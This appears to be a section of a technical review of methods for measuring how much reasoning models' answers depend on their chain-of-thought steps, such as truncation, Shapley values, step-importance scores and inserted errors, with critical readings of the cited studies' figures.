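Reasoning models, which are trained to write long traces before answering, often produce dozens of steps, compared with the four sentences Lanham and colleagues' model wrote. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) truncated 1,880 traces from four reasoning models, all of which had led to correct answers on GSM8K or the harder competition problems in MATH-500. They kept the first step of each trace, then the first two, and so on, each time ending the model's reasoning there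 and asking for its answer. They defined a trace's redundancy as 1 − k/N, where N is the total number of steps and k is the number kept when the answer first came out right.

Average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93% across the eight combinations of model and benchmark. In six of them, one step was enough for at least half of the traces. Redundancy was lower on harder problems, but it was still 46% to 85% at the highest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels.

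These figures do not show that the first step contained the solution, because Zhai and colleagues always kept at least one step. A model that could answer with no trace would get the same score as one that needed its first step. Removing every step, a dose that Lanham and colleagues included, would distinguish the two.

Zhai and colleagues also gave the same shortened traces to another model, GPT-4o mini. For Qwen3-30B's traces on MATH-500, redundancy was 91% when Qwen3 answered and 31% when GPT-4o mini did. Both models had the same text, so the difference came from the models. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is better at extracting answers from traces in its own style. It may also have been better at solving the rest of the problem without writing anything.

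### How much was removed, and from where

Truncation removes steps from the end of the trace, so it confounds the number of steps removed with their position. The last step is missing at every dose above zero, while the first is missing only when the whole trace is removed.

*Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares two ways of shortening reasoning traces to the same length. With full traces, a model answered 98.95% of questions correctly. Selectively removing redundant reflections lowered this to 93.70%, while cutting the traces from the beginning lowered it to 73.60%. Accuracy therefore differed by 20 points at the same dose, depending on which text was removed. Zhai and colleagues proposed checking their own results in a similar way, by comparing the first, middle and last steps of a trace with a random selection of the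 same size.

In the cisplatin trace from the exam question, the credit each step gets can depend on its position. Suppose either of the two steps alone was enough for the model to reach its answer. Truncation would remove the second step first, with no effect, and then the first, which would change the answer, so the first step would get all the credit. If the model had written the same two steps in the opposite order, the other step would get all the credit. Deleting one step at a time would give neither step any credit.

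Averaging over both orders of removal gives each step half. This average is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (2022) gives the general formula for a set of n parts:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of steps that leaves out step i. Here v(S) is the response when the trace contains only the steps in S, and the fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly those steps come before step i. For either cisplatin step, the value is ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½.

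In 2023, Leo Gao applied Shapley values to reasoning traces and found that some tokens mattered much more than others, and Lanham and colleagues presented truncation as a less computationally demanding alternative. *CoMAT* (2024) used Shapley values to divide credit among the stages of a procedure for solving mathematical problems. Calculating the values exactly requires an answer for every possible subset of steps, or about 1,000 subsets for a ten-step trace and about 10¹⁸ for a 60-step one.

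Sampling makes the calculation practical. *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) draws orderings at random and averages each part's effect over them, which gives an unbiased estimate. For a trace, the experimenter draws an ordering, deletes the steps one by one in that order, asks the model for an answer after each deletion, and credits each step with the change its deletion caused. Fifty orderings of a 20-step trace require about 1,000 answers.

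Each ordering also produces a complete removal curve. Averaging these curves gives a dose-response curve in which every step is equally likely to be missing at a given dose. An experimenter who wants only this curve, not a value for each step, can remove random subsets of steps of each size.

Random deletion also has drawbacks. A truncated trace is text the model wrote, but a trace with random gaps may contain "so that leaves 16" without the sum that led to it, and is more likely to be off-distribution. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* that later steps can still carry information that a deleted step supplied, as the line after the hypotenuse does in the triangle problem. Truncation removes both lines, so comparing the truncation and random-deletion curves helps reveal such cases.

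### Removing steps in order of importance

An experimenter can also rank steps by some measure of importance instead of choosing them by position or at random. Removing the least important steps first shows roughly how much of the trace the model can do without, while removing the most important first shows roughly how few removals it takes to change the answer. If the ranking is worthless, both curves will look like the one for random deletion, so the gap between the two tests the ranking.

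*SkillShapley* (2026) used this test on written instructions for AI agents. Performance fell fastest when the steps with the highest Shapley values were removed first, and more slowly when the order was random or based on the effect of deleting each step alone.

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, looked for the smallest set of steps that would still lead to the right answer. They took several precautions against counting steps as unnecessary for the wrong reasons:

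- They kept only problems that the model got wrong in at least four of five attempts without a trace, which excluded most cases of bypass.
- They removed "shortcut" steps that stated the answer or were enough to produce it alone.
- They used only the part of the trace that the model needed to reach its answer, leaving out any checking that came afterwards.

They then tried deleting the remaining steps one at a time, least important first. They kept a deletion only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and still assigned the shortened trace a fairly high probability. One ranking of importance used the model's gradients, which measure how strongly a step influences the probabilities of later steps. Another came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rated each step's importance after reading the trace, and a third was random.

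For gpt-oss-20b on a set of competition problems, the gradient ranking left 23% of the steps, the random order 26% and Gemini's ranking 32%. Across five models and two sets of problems, the gradient ranking left the fewest steps in nine of ten comparisons, and Gemini's left the most in all ten. The random order did nearly as well as the gradients partly because the procedure rejects any deletion that spoils the answer. A bad ranking would do more harm to a curve made by deleting steps regardless of their effect on the answer.

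Li and colleagues drew such a curve for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, using 50 traces that had led to correct answers. To score a step, they retrained a copy of the model to make it less likely to write that step, then measured how much its confidence in the answer changed. Removing low-scoring steps preserved accuracy better than removing steps that received little attention or had low entropy, especially when they removed most of the trace. They always hid the step that stated the final answer so that the model couldn't copy it.

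Ranked removal can also give a biased curve if the experimenter uses the same noisy answers to rank the steps and to draw the curve. Some steps will be ranked least important because they looked harmless by luck, and the start of the curve will look too flat. The experimenter can avoid this by ranking steps on one set of runs and drawing the curve from another.

### The True-Thinking Score

A ranking based on deleting single steps misses steps that duplicate others. Zhao, Sun and colleagues designed a score to deal with this in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (2025, revised 2026). In a LessWrong post, Zhao and colleagues explain that a step can contribute in two ways. An "and" step works together with earlier steps, so the model needs all of them. An "or" step is an alternative to earlier steps, such as a check that reaches the same result by another method. Altering an "or" step has no effect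 while the earlier steps are intact, even if the model uses it.

They therefore test each step s in two contexts, one with the earlier steps intact and one with the numbers in those steps altered. In each context, they compare the original step with an altered version, s′. They add the cue "The final result is" directly after the step and measure the model's probability for y\*, the answer it gives after its full trace. They alter a step by raising or lowering numbers in it by 1, 2 or 3, or by deleting the step if it has no numbers.

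Necessity = P(y\* | intact context, s) − P(y\* | intact context, s′)

Sufficiency = P(y\* | altered context, s) − P(y\* | altered context, s′)

True-Thinking Score = ½ (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

The absolute values mean that a step also scores highly if it makes the final answer less likely. Here is an invented example of a check that the model uses:

| | Probability with original step | Probability with altered step | Difference |
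|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Earlier steps altered | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Its score is ½ × (0.01 + 0.60) = 0.305. A test with only the intact context would have given it 0.01.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it changes the model's confidence by at most half a percentage point on average. On competition problems from the MATH dataset, nearly 60% of steps were decorative in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps, but not always.

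Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations, but some appeared to be second thoughts. In one trace, the model found that the side of an octagon was about 4.142 inches and rounded it to 4.14. It then wrote "Wait", recalculated the figure with more decimal places and got 4.14 again. Each step of the recalculation scored below 0.005.

On AIME competition problems, reasoning steps from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen scored about 0.03 on average. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7.

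The score may underrate early steps. Zhao and colleagues make the model answer immediately after the step they are testing, without the later steps. If the model is still far from a solution, its probability for the final answer may be close to zero whether or not they alter the step, even if everything that follows depends on it. Li and colleagues argue that a similar family of scores can undervalue preparatory steps for this reason. Zhao and colleagues did find higher scores later in traces, which fits this objection, but late steps may also actually matter more. It is safer to conclude from a low score that a step has no immediate effect on the answer than that it is decorative.

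### Pruning low-scoring and high-scoring steps

Even if each low-scoring step has almost no effect alone, removing many of them at once could still have a large effect. Zhao and colleagues tested this by ranking the steps in Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces on MATH and removing increasing shares of them, starting from either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps first. When they removed the lowest-scoring steps first, the model kept most of its accuracy until about half the steps were gone, and it had lost a little more by the time 70% were gone.

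The gap between the curves is good evidence that the score identifies steps that matter to the answer. It also partly answers the objection about early steps, because removing the low-scoring half of the trace would have hurt performance substantially if that half had contained much essential preparation. But the model wrote the remaining steps with the deleted ones in context, so they could contain the deleted steps' results. The curve therefore doesn't establish that the model could have written the shorter trace from scratch.

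Zhao and colleagues addressed that question more directly with a training experiment. They removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from 300 traces and fine-tuned a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on what was left. The model then wrote its own, shorter traces on new problems. On MATH, its accuracy stayed at 88% while the average trace shrank from 732 tokens to 488. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 76% to 87% while the average trace shrank from 349 tokens to 279.

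The paper's abstract gives the saving as 66%, but going from 732 tokens to 488 is a cut of one third. The new traces are 67% as long as the old ones, so the abstract's figure may be the share that remained, not the share removed. On GSM8K the cut was 20%. Both cuts are well below the 50% of steps the researchers removed from the training traces.

### Whether readers can tell which steps matter

These experiments would be unnecessary if people could identify the important steps by reading. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, compared readers' judgments with the effects of deletion. They used traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 GSM8K problems. They deleted one sentence before a target sentence, had the model rewrite the target, and used another model to rate the similarity of the two versions from the original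 and edited traces. They counted a deletion as influential if the rating was 2 or less out of 10, and as having no influence if it was 8 or more.

Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they read a trace up to the target sentence and picked the one sentence, out of four earlier ones, whose removal would change the target. They also saw how the changed sentence would begin. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a significant difference.

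Agreement among the participants was not a reliable sign that an answer was correct either. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right on 10 of the 25 (40%). (The abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions.) Accuracy was 38% for DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21% for Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing.

One of the questions suggests why the task was so hard. The problem says that James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because deleting it led the model to start its next sentence differently. A reader might instead choose the earlier sentence in the trace that gives the length of a sprint, but deleting that sentence had no effect, presumably because the model could still find the figure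 in the problem.

Levy and colleagues therefore measured which sentences affect the wording and direction of a later sentence, not which affect the answer. Some of these effects could be caused by the gap a deletion leaves in the text. Their result is strong evidence that people can't predict the effects of single deletions on easy problems, but weaker evidence that people misunderstand what a model's answer depends on.

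Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used resampling instead of deletion to measure each step's effect on the final answer, and compared these effects with the judgments of other models. At each step of a trace, they had the model continue from there 50 times and recorded how often it reached its original answer. A step's importance is the change in this rate from just before the step to just after it. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar remarks about perhaps having made an error. The first left the rate unchanged. The second led the model to find a sign error in the position of a point, and raised the rate from about 52% to 94%.

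They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it had changed the rate by more than 10 percentage points. About 1.8% of steps in traces from Qwen3-1.7B met this standard. In traces that led to correct answers, self-checks and expressions of uncertainty were among the steps most likely to be consequential. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that many self-checks are decorative, since it may be that most checks find nothing and a few rescue the solution.

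Resampling measures something different from removal. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that can correctly evaluate a logical expression from any point in its trace. A step that works out part of the expression may be essential to the solution, but it has zero importance under resampling because the model would have written an equivalent step anyway. For the same reason, a high rate at the start of a trace doesn't mean the model already has the answer. It may still need to write out its reasoning, which truncation prevents and resampling allows.

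Four models then read the traces and rated the importance of each step. Du and colleagues measured how well the ratings ranked the rare consequential steps above the others. They compared the result with a noise ceiling, the best score possible to expect given the random error in 50 continuations. The best model, Qwen3.6-27B, scored a ninth of the ceiling. Larger models did better than smaller ones, so a stronger model might close some of this gap.

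Training helped, but mainly for traces that ended in wrong answers. Du and colleagues fine-tuned the same four models on measured importance. Among the top 0.5% of steps in each of the stronger models' rankings, 55% to 60% were consequential in traces with wrong answers. Only 8% to 16% were consequential in traces with right answers, although the maximum possible was 72%. Traces with wrong answers may be easier because the decisive mistake was often in the step that stated the answer, which a judge can find without following the reasoning.

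Nikankin and colleagues found a similar weakness in a stronger judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave it equal numbers of steps that their deletion procedure had kept and removed, and it distinguished the two with at most 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes trained on the activations of the model that wrote the trace reached at least 80%. The labels came from the gradient ranking, which could favor a method that also uses the model's internals, so Nikankin and colleagues repeated the probe experiment with other labels.

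## Writing errors into reasoning steps

An experimenter can put an error into a step instead of removing it, and see whether the error carries through to the answer. In a directed edit, the experimenter replaces a correct value with a wrong one and works out beforehand which answer should follow. In the triangle problem, changing the hypotenuse from 13 to 16 should change the perimeter from 30 to 33.

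Writing in an error gives stronger evidence than removing a step, because it predicts a particular wrong answer. If a model stops answering 30 after a step is removed, it may have needed the step, or the gap may have confused it. A confused model could give almost any number but would rarely give 33, so a model that answers 33 has almost certainly used the 16.

Matching the predicted answer is weaker evidence when a question has few possible answers. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so a confused model will often give the predicted answer by accident. With four options, a model that picks a wrong option at random matches the prediction a third of the time.

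The options in a multiple-choice question may also not include the answer that the mistake should lead to. Lanham and colleagues had a language model rewrite one sentence of each trace to contain a mistake, and the model under test then wrote the rest of the trace. In the question about TV owners, the mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model carried this through to 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues observe that the model often picks the closest option in such cases, but the closest here was 7.2%, its original answer. If the model had chosen 7.2%, the test would have recorded no effect, even though the mistake had changed the whole calculation.

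Their AOC for inserted mistakes ranged from 0.07 on easy science questions to 0.52 on algebra, and on every task it was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than for truncation. They recorded whether the answer changed, but not whether it changed to the one the mistake implied, so we can't tell from these figures whether the model followed the mistake or the mistake disrupted its reasoning. Rewriting the rest of a trace can also change the answer even when the trace contains no mistake.

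### Outcomes and doses

Recording which answer the model gives, and not just whether it changed, distinguishes four outcomes. In the triangle problem they would look like this:

| Outcome | What the model does after reading that the hypotenuse is 16 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the edit | Adds 5 + 12 + 16 | 33 |
| Repairs the error | Goes back to 13, with or without comment | 30 |
| Makes another error | Adds 5 + 12 + 16 incorrectly | 35, for example |
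| Gives no valid answer | Stops, or writes something unusable | None |

Merging these categories can mislead. Jia and Mu count any wrong answer as a propagated error. When they inserted sentences such as "It is definitively the case that the answer is X" into arithmetic solutions, Llama-3.1-8B wrote nothing further in 97.7% of runs, apparently because the sentence looked like the end of the solution. Jia and Mu counted these runs as propagated errors but left them out of their main results, because an empty continuation does not show that the model used the false statement.

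The dose can be the number of errors, their size or their position. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, varied the number. They took correct traces from nine open-weight reasoning models, cut each trace about 30% of the way through, and had another model add a wrong step. The original model wrote a paragraph, received another wrong step, and so on, up to five times. These are the percentages of correct answers on logic problems for three of the models:

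| Wrong steps inserted | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4 | 94.2 | 99.8 |
| 2 | 52.0 | 90.5 | 99.5 |
| 3 | 48.4 | 89.4 | 99.3 |
| 4 | 47.2 | 86.3 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 45.6 | 84.9 | 99.1 |

The smallest model lost 18 points between one inserted error and five, and the largest lost less than one point. However, the experiment did not include a condition with no inserted errors for comparison. All the models had solved every problem once, but the smallest may have solved some by luck, so it might have scored well below 100% on a second attempt even with no inserted errors.

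Some of the steps counted as wrong may have been correct. One problem is to find a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times itself when a 5 is placed in front of it. Von Recum and colleagues give an example of a wrong step in which the model writes that 500 plus the number is 12 less than nine times the number. This step restates the problem correctly and leads to the right answer, 64. A model that continues from it and gets the right answer has not recovered from an error, so if such cases are common, the recovery rates are too high. An experimenter can avoid this by generating errors with a fixed rule or by checking each one.

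Jia and Mu varied the size of the error by replacing a number n with n + 1, 2n or 2n + 3. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-9B gave a wrong answer in 6.1%, 5.9% and 8.6% of cases. On harder arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, the figures were 68.1%, 66.4% and 64.5%. We would expect a nearly flat curve if the model either uses the altered number or doesn't, since using any wrong number makes the answer wrong. If the model had been checking whether numbers were plausible, it should have caught the larger errors more often. But even the largest error only roughly doubled the number, and a far less plausible number might have produced a different result.

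Errors placed a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through a trace led to wrong answers in 33.5%, 27.4% and 22.5% of cases. Earlier errors also have more steps after them, so these rates alone don't show that early steps matter more. When nine or more steps remained, 41.0% of errors led to wrong answers, compared with 19.7% when one or two remained. Among traces with three or four steps remaining, the rates for the three positions were 29.4%, 23.1% and 30.6%, with no steady decline.

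### The box-swap study

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) uses a task in which the effect of every edit can be worked out exactly. Four boxes contain the letters A to D. The prompt gives three worked examples, the starting arrangement and a list of 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 or 24 swaps. The model writes the full arrangement after each swap, and then the final one. To test whether models rely on these written steps, Xin gave each model the start of a solution with its last arrangement replaced by a different valid one, and had the model continue.

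Here is a problem with four swaps, in which the experimenter changes the arrangement after step 2:

| Step | Boxes swapped | Correct arrangement | Arrangement if the model follows the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D | A B C D |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D | B A C D |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | B C A D | **C B A D** (edited) |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | B C D A | C B D A |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | D C B A | D B C A |

The edit exchanged B and C, and they are still exchanged at the end. A swap can never turn two different arrangements into the same one, so each of the 23 wrong arrangements leads to a different wrong answer. A model that answered at random would give the predicted answer once in 24 attempts. The model can't get that answer by copying the edited line either, because at least one swap always remains.

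Xin tested 25 open-weight models on 1,800 problems each. Among the Qwen3 models, those with 0.6 billion parameters followed the edit in 16% of cases before post-training (the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant) and 18% after it. Those with 14 billion followed it in 97% and 100%. From 4 billion parameters upward, post-training made little difference. These are the results for some of the post-trained models, in percent:

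| Model | Follows edit | Follows edit, given correct earlier steps | Repairs | Other error | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 18 | 44 | 3 | 55 | 24 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 85 | 86 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 91 | 91 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7 | 14 | 3 | 84 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73 | 76 | 2 | 12 | 13 |

The models could rarely bypass their written steps. Xin called a model capable if its own steps were correct up to the position of the edit in at least half of the problems. Without written steps, the 12 capable models in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families averaged 4.1% accuracy on problems with four or more swaps, which is no better than guessing. They sometimes solved two-swap problems, where accuracy rose from 9% in the smallest post-trained Qwen3 model to 58% in the largest.

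A model that can't keep track of the letters will fail to follow an edit even if it relies on every line it reads. Xin therefore repeated the analysis using only problems in which the model's own unedited steps had been correct up to the edit. The rate at which Qwen3 0.6B followed edits rose from 18% to 44%, still far below the 14B model's rate. Among the capable models, larger ones also tended to follow edits more often. Xin concludes that a small model's answer depends less on its steps, even when those steps are correct.

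This control is incomplete, because following an edit also requires the model to carry out the remaining swaps correctly. A model that gets each swap right 95% of the time has only a 54% chance of completing 12 in a row (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54), so it would follow about half of such edits even if it relied on its trace completely. The small models' failures fit this explanation, because they rarely ended at the true arrangement, where a model ignoring the edit would end, or at the edited one, and mostly ended at neither. Among runs that ended on either the edited path or the true one, Qwen3 0.6B followed the edit about 86% of the time. Most of the increase in edit-following with model size therefore seems to come from better tracking, not greater reliance on the trace. Measuring how often models finish correctly when started from the same point with the correct arrangement would provide the missing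 baseline.

A model could repair the edit by redoing a single swap, because the previous line of the trace is still correct and visible. In the example above, it could redo the second swap from the line for step 1. Xin argues instead that the model would have to silently work through every earlier swap again. The models almost never repaired the edit, perhaps because the format discouraged it. The worked examples contain only arrangements that follow from the line before, with no place for a correction, and Xin turned off the Qwen3 models' separate thinking mode. A reasoning model that can write freely might repair many more of these edits.

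### Measuring the loss of confidence

For many tasks, an experimenter can write a plausible error without being able to work out its exact consequence. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure how much such an error reduces the model's confidence in the correct answer. Their score, Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD), uses logits, the raw scores that a network gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. The model's margin is

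LD = (highest logit of a correct answer − highest logit of any other token) / S

where S is the average spread of the model's logits on unaltered traces. The score is then

NLDD = 100 × (LD for the full trace − LD for the corrupted trace) / |LD for the full trace|

If the margin falls from 8 to 2, the score is 75. A score of 0 means the error did not change the margin, and a negative score means the model became more confident in the right answer. Dividing by the margin for the full trace makes scores comparable between models. Ye and colleagues include S for this purpose, but it is the same constant in every margin, so it cancels out of the final score.

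They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K, on matching brackets, and on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories. In each trace they corrupted one step, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32" or "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus", and deleted everything after it. Several filters reduced the risk that a model was reacting to strange text:

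- They used only questions that the model answered correctly with the unaltered trace.
- The corrupted version could differ in length by at most two tokens.
- Its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the model finds a text, could be at most 1.5 times the original's on GSM8K and 3.5 times on the other tasks.
- They dropped cases in which the original margin was almost zero, since dividing by it would have produced enormous scores.

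On GSM8K, the scores were 96.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, 96.1 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61.5 for Gemma-2-9B. On PrOntoQA, they were 20.6 for Llama, 84.3 for DeepSeek-Coder and −52.5 for Gemma. Gemma answered 99% of the PrOntoQA questions correctly, yet corrupting its trace increased its margin by about half.

Gemma's score of −52.5 means that changing the trace had a large effect, in an unexpected direction. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma's reasoning is a rationalization on which its answer doesn't depend, but in that case the score would be close to zero. The answers are true or false, so one possible explanation is that a corrupted step such as "No wumpus is a zumpus" pushes the model toward "false". When "false" is right, a model that uses the corrupted step becomes more confident in the correct answer. Another possible explanation is that the deleted later steps had been lowering its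 confidence. Working out which answer each corruption implies, as in a directed edit, would help to choose between these explanations.

### What cutting off the later steps does

An NLDD score compares a full trace with one that has an error in step k and nothing after it, so it measures the effect of losing the later steps as well as the effect of the error. Suppose the margin is 10 with the full trace, 4 if the trace stops after a correct step 3, and 3 if it stops after a corrupted step 3. The score is 70, but 60 of those points come from losing the later steps and only 10 from the error. Comparing two traces that both stop at step 3, one correct and one corrupted, would isolate the effect of the error.

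A low score is ambiguous too. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that it could mean that the model makes little use of step k, or that the steps before it were already enough for the answer. This affects their main finding, a "reasoning horizon" at 70–85% of the way through a trace, beyond which they say further steps have little or negative effect. They define the horizon as the step with the highest average score, leaving out the first step. Its positions were:

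| Task | Llama | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (8 steps) | 6 (75%) | 5 (63%) | 6 (75%) |
| Bracket matching (12 steps) | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
| PrOntoQA (16 steps) | 16 (100%) | 16 (100%) | 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine horizons fall between 70% and 85% of the way through the trace. In two others the horizon is the last step, so no steps follow it. Gemma's horizon on PrOntoQA means something different from the rest, because its average there was −22.9. If the highest score is negative, it marks the step whose corruption changed the model's confidence least, not most. These results are a weak basis for a general rule, such as Ye and colleagues' suggestion that the final 15–30% of a trace could be pruned.

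The late peaks also seem to conflict with Jia and Mu's finding that early errors do more harm. However, Ye and colleagues demand an answer immediately after the error, so a corrupted step near the end may be the calculation that the model was about to report. The True-Thinking Score, which also relies on forced immediate answers, tends to be higher late in a trace as well. Jia and Mu let the model write the rest of its solution, which gives an early error time to spread. Whether early or late steps appear more important therefore depends partly on whether the model can continue after the error.

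### Whether larger models rely less on their traces

Lanham and colleagues concluded that, on most of the tasks they studied, larger models rely less on their traces. In their comparison of models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, reliance peaked at 13 billion. But Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* that this comparison used the share of questions on which a model gave the same answer with and without a trace, rather than truncation or inserted mistakes, which would have taken too much computing to run on every model.

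That share can be high for a reason unrelated to reasoning. A weak model may favor one letter whatever the question, and so choose B both times. Bentham and colleagues repeated the comparison with three families of open models and corrected for this bias:

Corrected score = (share of same answers with and without a trace) / (share of same letters after shuffling the options)

A higher score means less reliance. After the correction, the smallest Pythia models no longer seemed to ignore their traces. But the larger Llama 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, still relied less on their traces by both measures. Answer bias can therefore explain the apparently low reliance of very small models, but not that of large ones.

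The corrected score was closely related to accuracy (R² = 0.74, compared with 0.025 before the correction), which led Bentham and colleagues to doubt that it measures anything more than capability. The formula itself probably produces part of this relationship. A model that always picks B scores 1/1 = 1. A model that usually knows the right answer, and gives the same answer with and without a trace 95% of the time, scores roughly 0.95/0.25 = 3.8, because with four options the right one keeps its letter only about a quarter of the time after shuffling. The correction therefore raises the scores of accurate models whether or not they use their traces.

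Experiments with inserted errors have found opposite effects of model size. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the start of a GSM8K solution, either correct or with a wrong equation inserted. The error reduced Ministral 3B's accuracy from 80% to 22% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 96% to 61%. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell only from 99% to 92%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's did not fall. Larger models generally followed errors less in this test, but more in the box-swap study.

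Xin attributes the difference to the task. An arithmetic error usually contradicts information in the question, so a capable model can recalculate the value. If a task needs more steps than a model can do internally, the model has to use what it has written. Jia and Mu's results support this. Numerical errors led Gemma-2-9B to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on the harder arithmetic problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, which was less accurate, the figures were about 12% and 78%.

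But a model may still follow a trace that it could do without. Qwen3 14B failed to follow the edit in only about 7 of Xin's 1,800 problems. Even if all of those failures were among the 300 problems with just two swaps, the model followed the edit in at least 97% of them, although it could solve 58% without writing any steps. By Lanham and colleagues' comparison, that 58% would be evidence that the model didn't need its trace, but the directed edit shows that it used the trace almost every time.

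Larger models are better at solving problems without a trace and at catching errors, which lowers measured reliance. They are also better at carrying an altered value through the remaining steps, so they follow edits more often. Which effect is larger depends on the difficulty of the problem, how easy the error is to spot, and whether the format allows a correction. The range of sizes tested also matters, because Xin's largest model had 14 billion parameters, and much stronger models may do long sequences of swaps internally. There may be no general answer to whether scale reduces reliance. A useful comparison would give models of many sizes the same problems and record both their accuracy without a trace and their response to a directed edit.

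### When a model repairs the error

If a model still gives the correct answer after an edit, it may have ignored the altered step or read and rejected it. Measured reliance is low in both cases, but a model that repairs an error has processed the trace.

Aravindan and Kejriwal describe several responses to such errors. One problem involves a boy with 14 buttons who receives 42 more and then gives half away. When the solution gave 42 + 14 as 54, GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27, which follows from the error, instead of the correct 28. In another problem, the solution gave 40 − 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash called the 89 a typo and used 33. Mistral Large began by proposing to review the solution for mistakes, then used 33 without mentioning the 89.

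If Mistral Large had left out its opening remark, the text would not have shown whether it had rejected the 89 or ignored it. This ambiguity makes repairs hard to count. Jia and Mu had a language model sort 15,336 continuations that reached the right answer into silent bypass and self-correction. The share it labeled as bypass ranged from 4% to 89% across four sets of instructions. Two people who labeled a sample of 500 agreed 97% of the time, but they labeled as bypass most of the continuations that the main results had classed as self-correction. The rate of wrong answers does not depend on this distinction, so it is a safer basis for a dose-response curve.

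Better evidence of repair can come from comparing what the model writes after an altered step with what it writes after an unaltered one. For this comparison, von Recum and colleagues counted expressions of doubt, such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right." About 15% of sentences in ordinary traces expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after most kinds of edit and returned to normal within about five sentences. This suggests the models were often reacting to the inserted text, even when their answers didn't change.

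Longer traces are another sign of repair, but an unfamiliar sentence can lengthen a trace even if it is correct. In QwQ-32B, a wrong step made the trace 16% longer, while a correct step written by another model made it 8% longer, so about half of the increase may be unrelated to the error. In Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the increases were 390% for wrong steps and 404% for correct ones, so its longer traces are not evidence of repair.

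To test whether expressing doubt causes a model to recover, von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" after each edit. This raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points when the edit inserted the opening of an unrelated trace near the start of the reasoning, but by less than one point on average when the edit was a wrong step. The experiment gives little support to the idea that models correct wrong steps because they express doubt, although most models already recovered from wrong steps almost every time, which left little room for improvement.

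A high repair rate is also weak evidence of how a model treats correct steps. A model can reject "40 − 7 = 89" because the subtraction is easy to check, but it might still rely on a correct result that would take many steps to derive. An experimenter can test this by varying how hard the error is to detect. If the model repairs obvious errors but follows subtle ones, it is using the trace while checking what it can.

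### Hand-written and resampled edits

A model may reject an edit because the edit is wrong, or because it is unlike anything the model would have written at that point. To rule out the second reason, the experimenter can have the model write the replacement. The experimenter stops the trace before the target sentence, samples many new versions of that sentence, and keeps those with the desired meaning.

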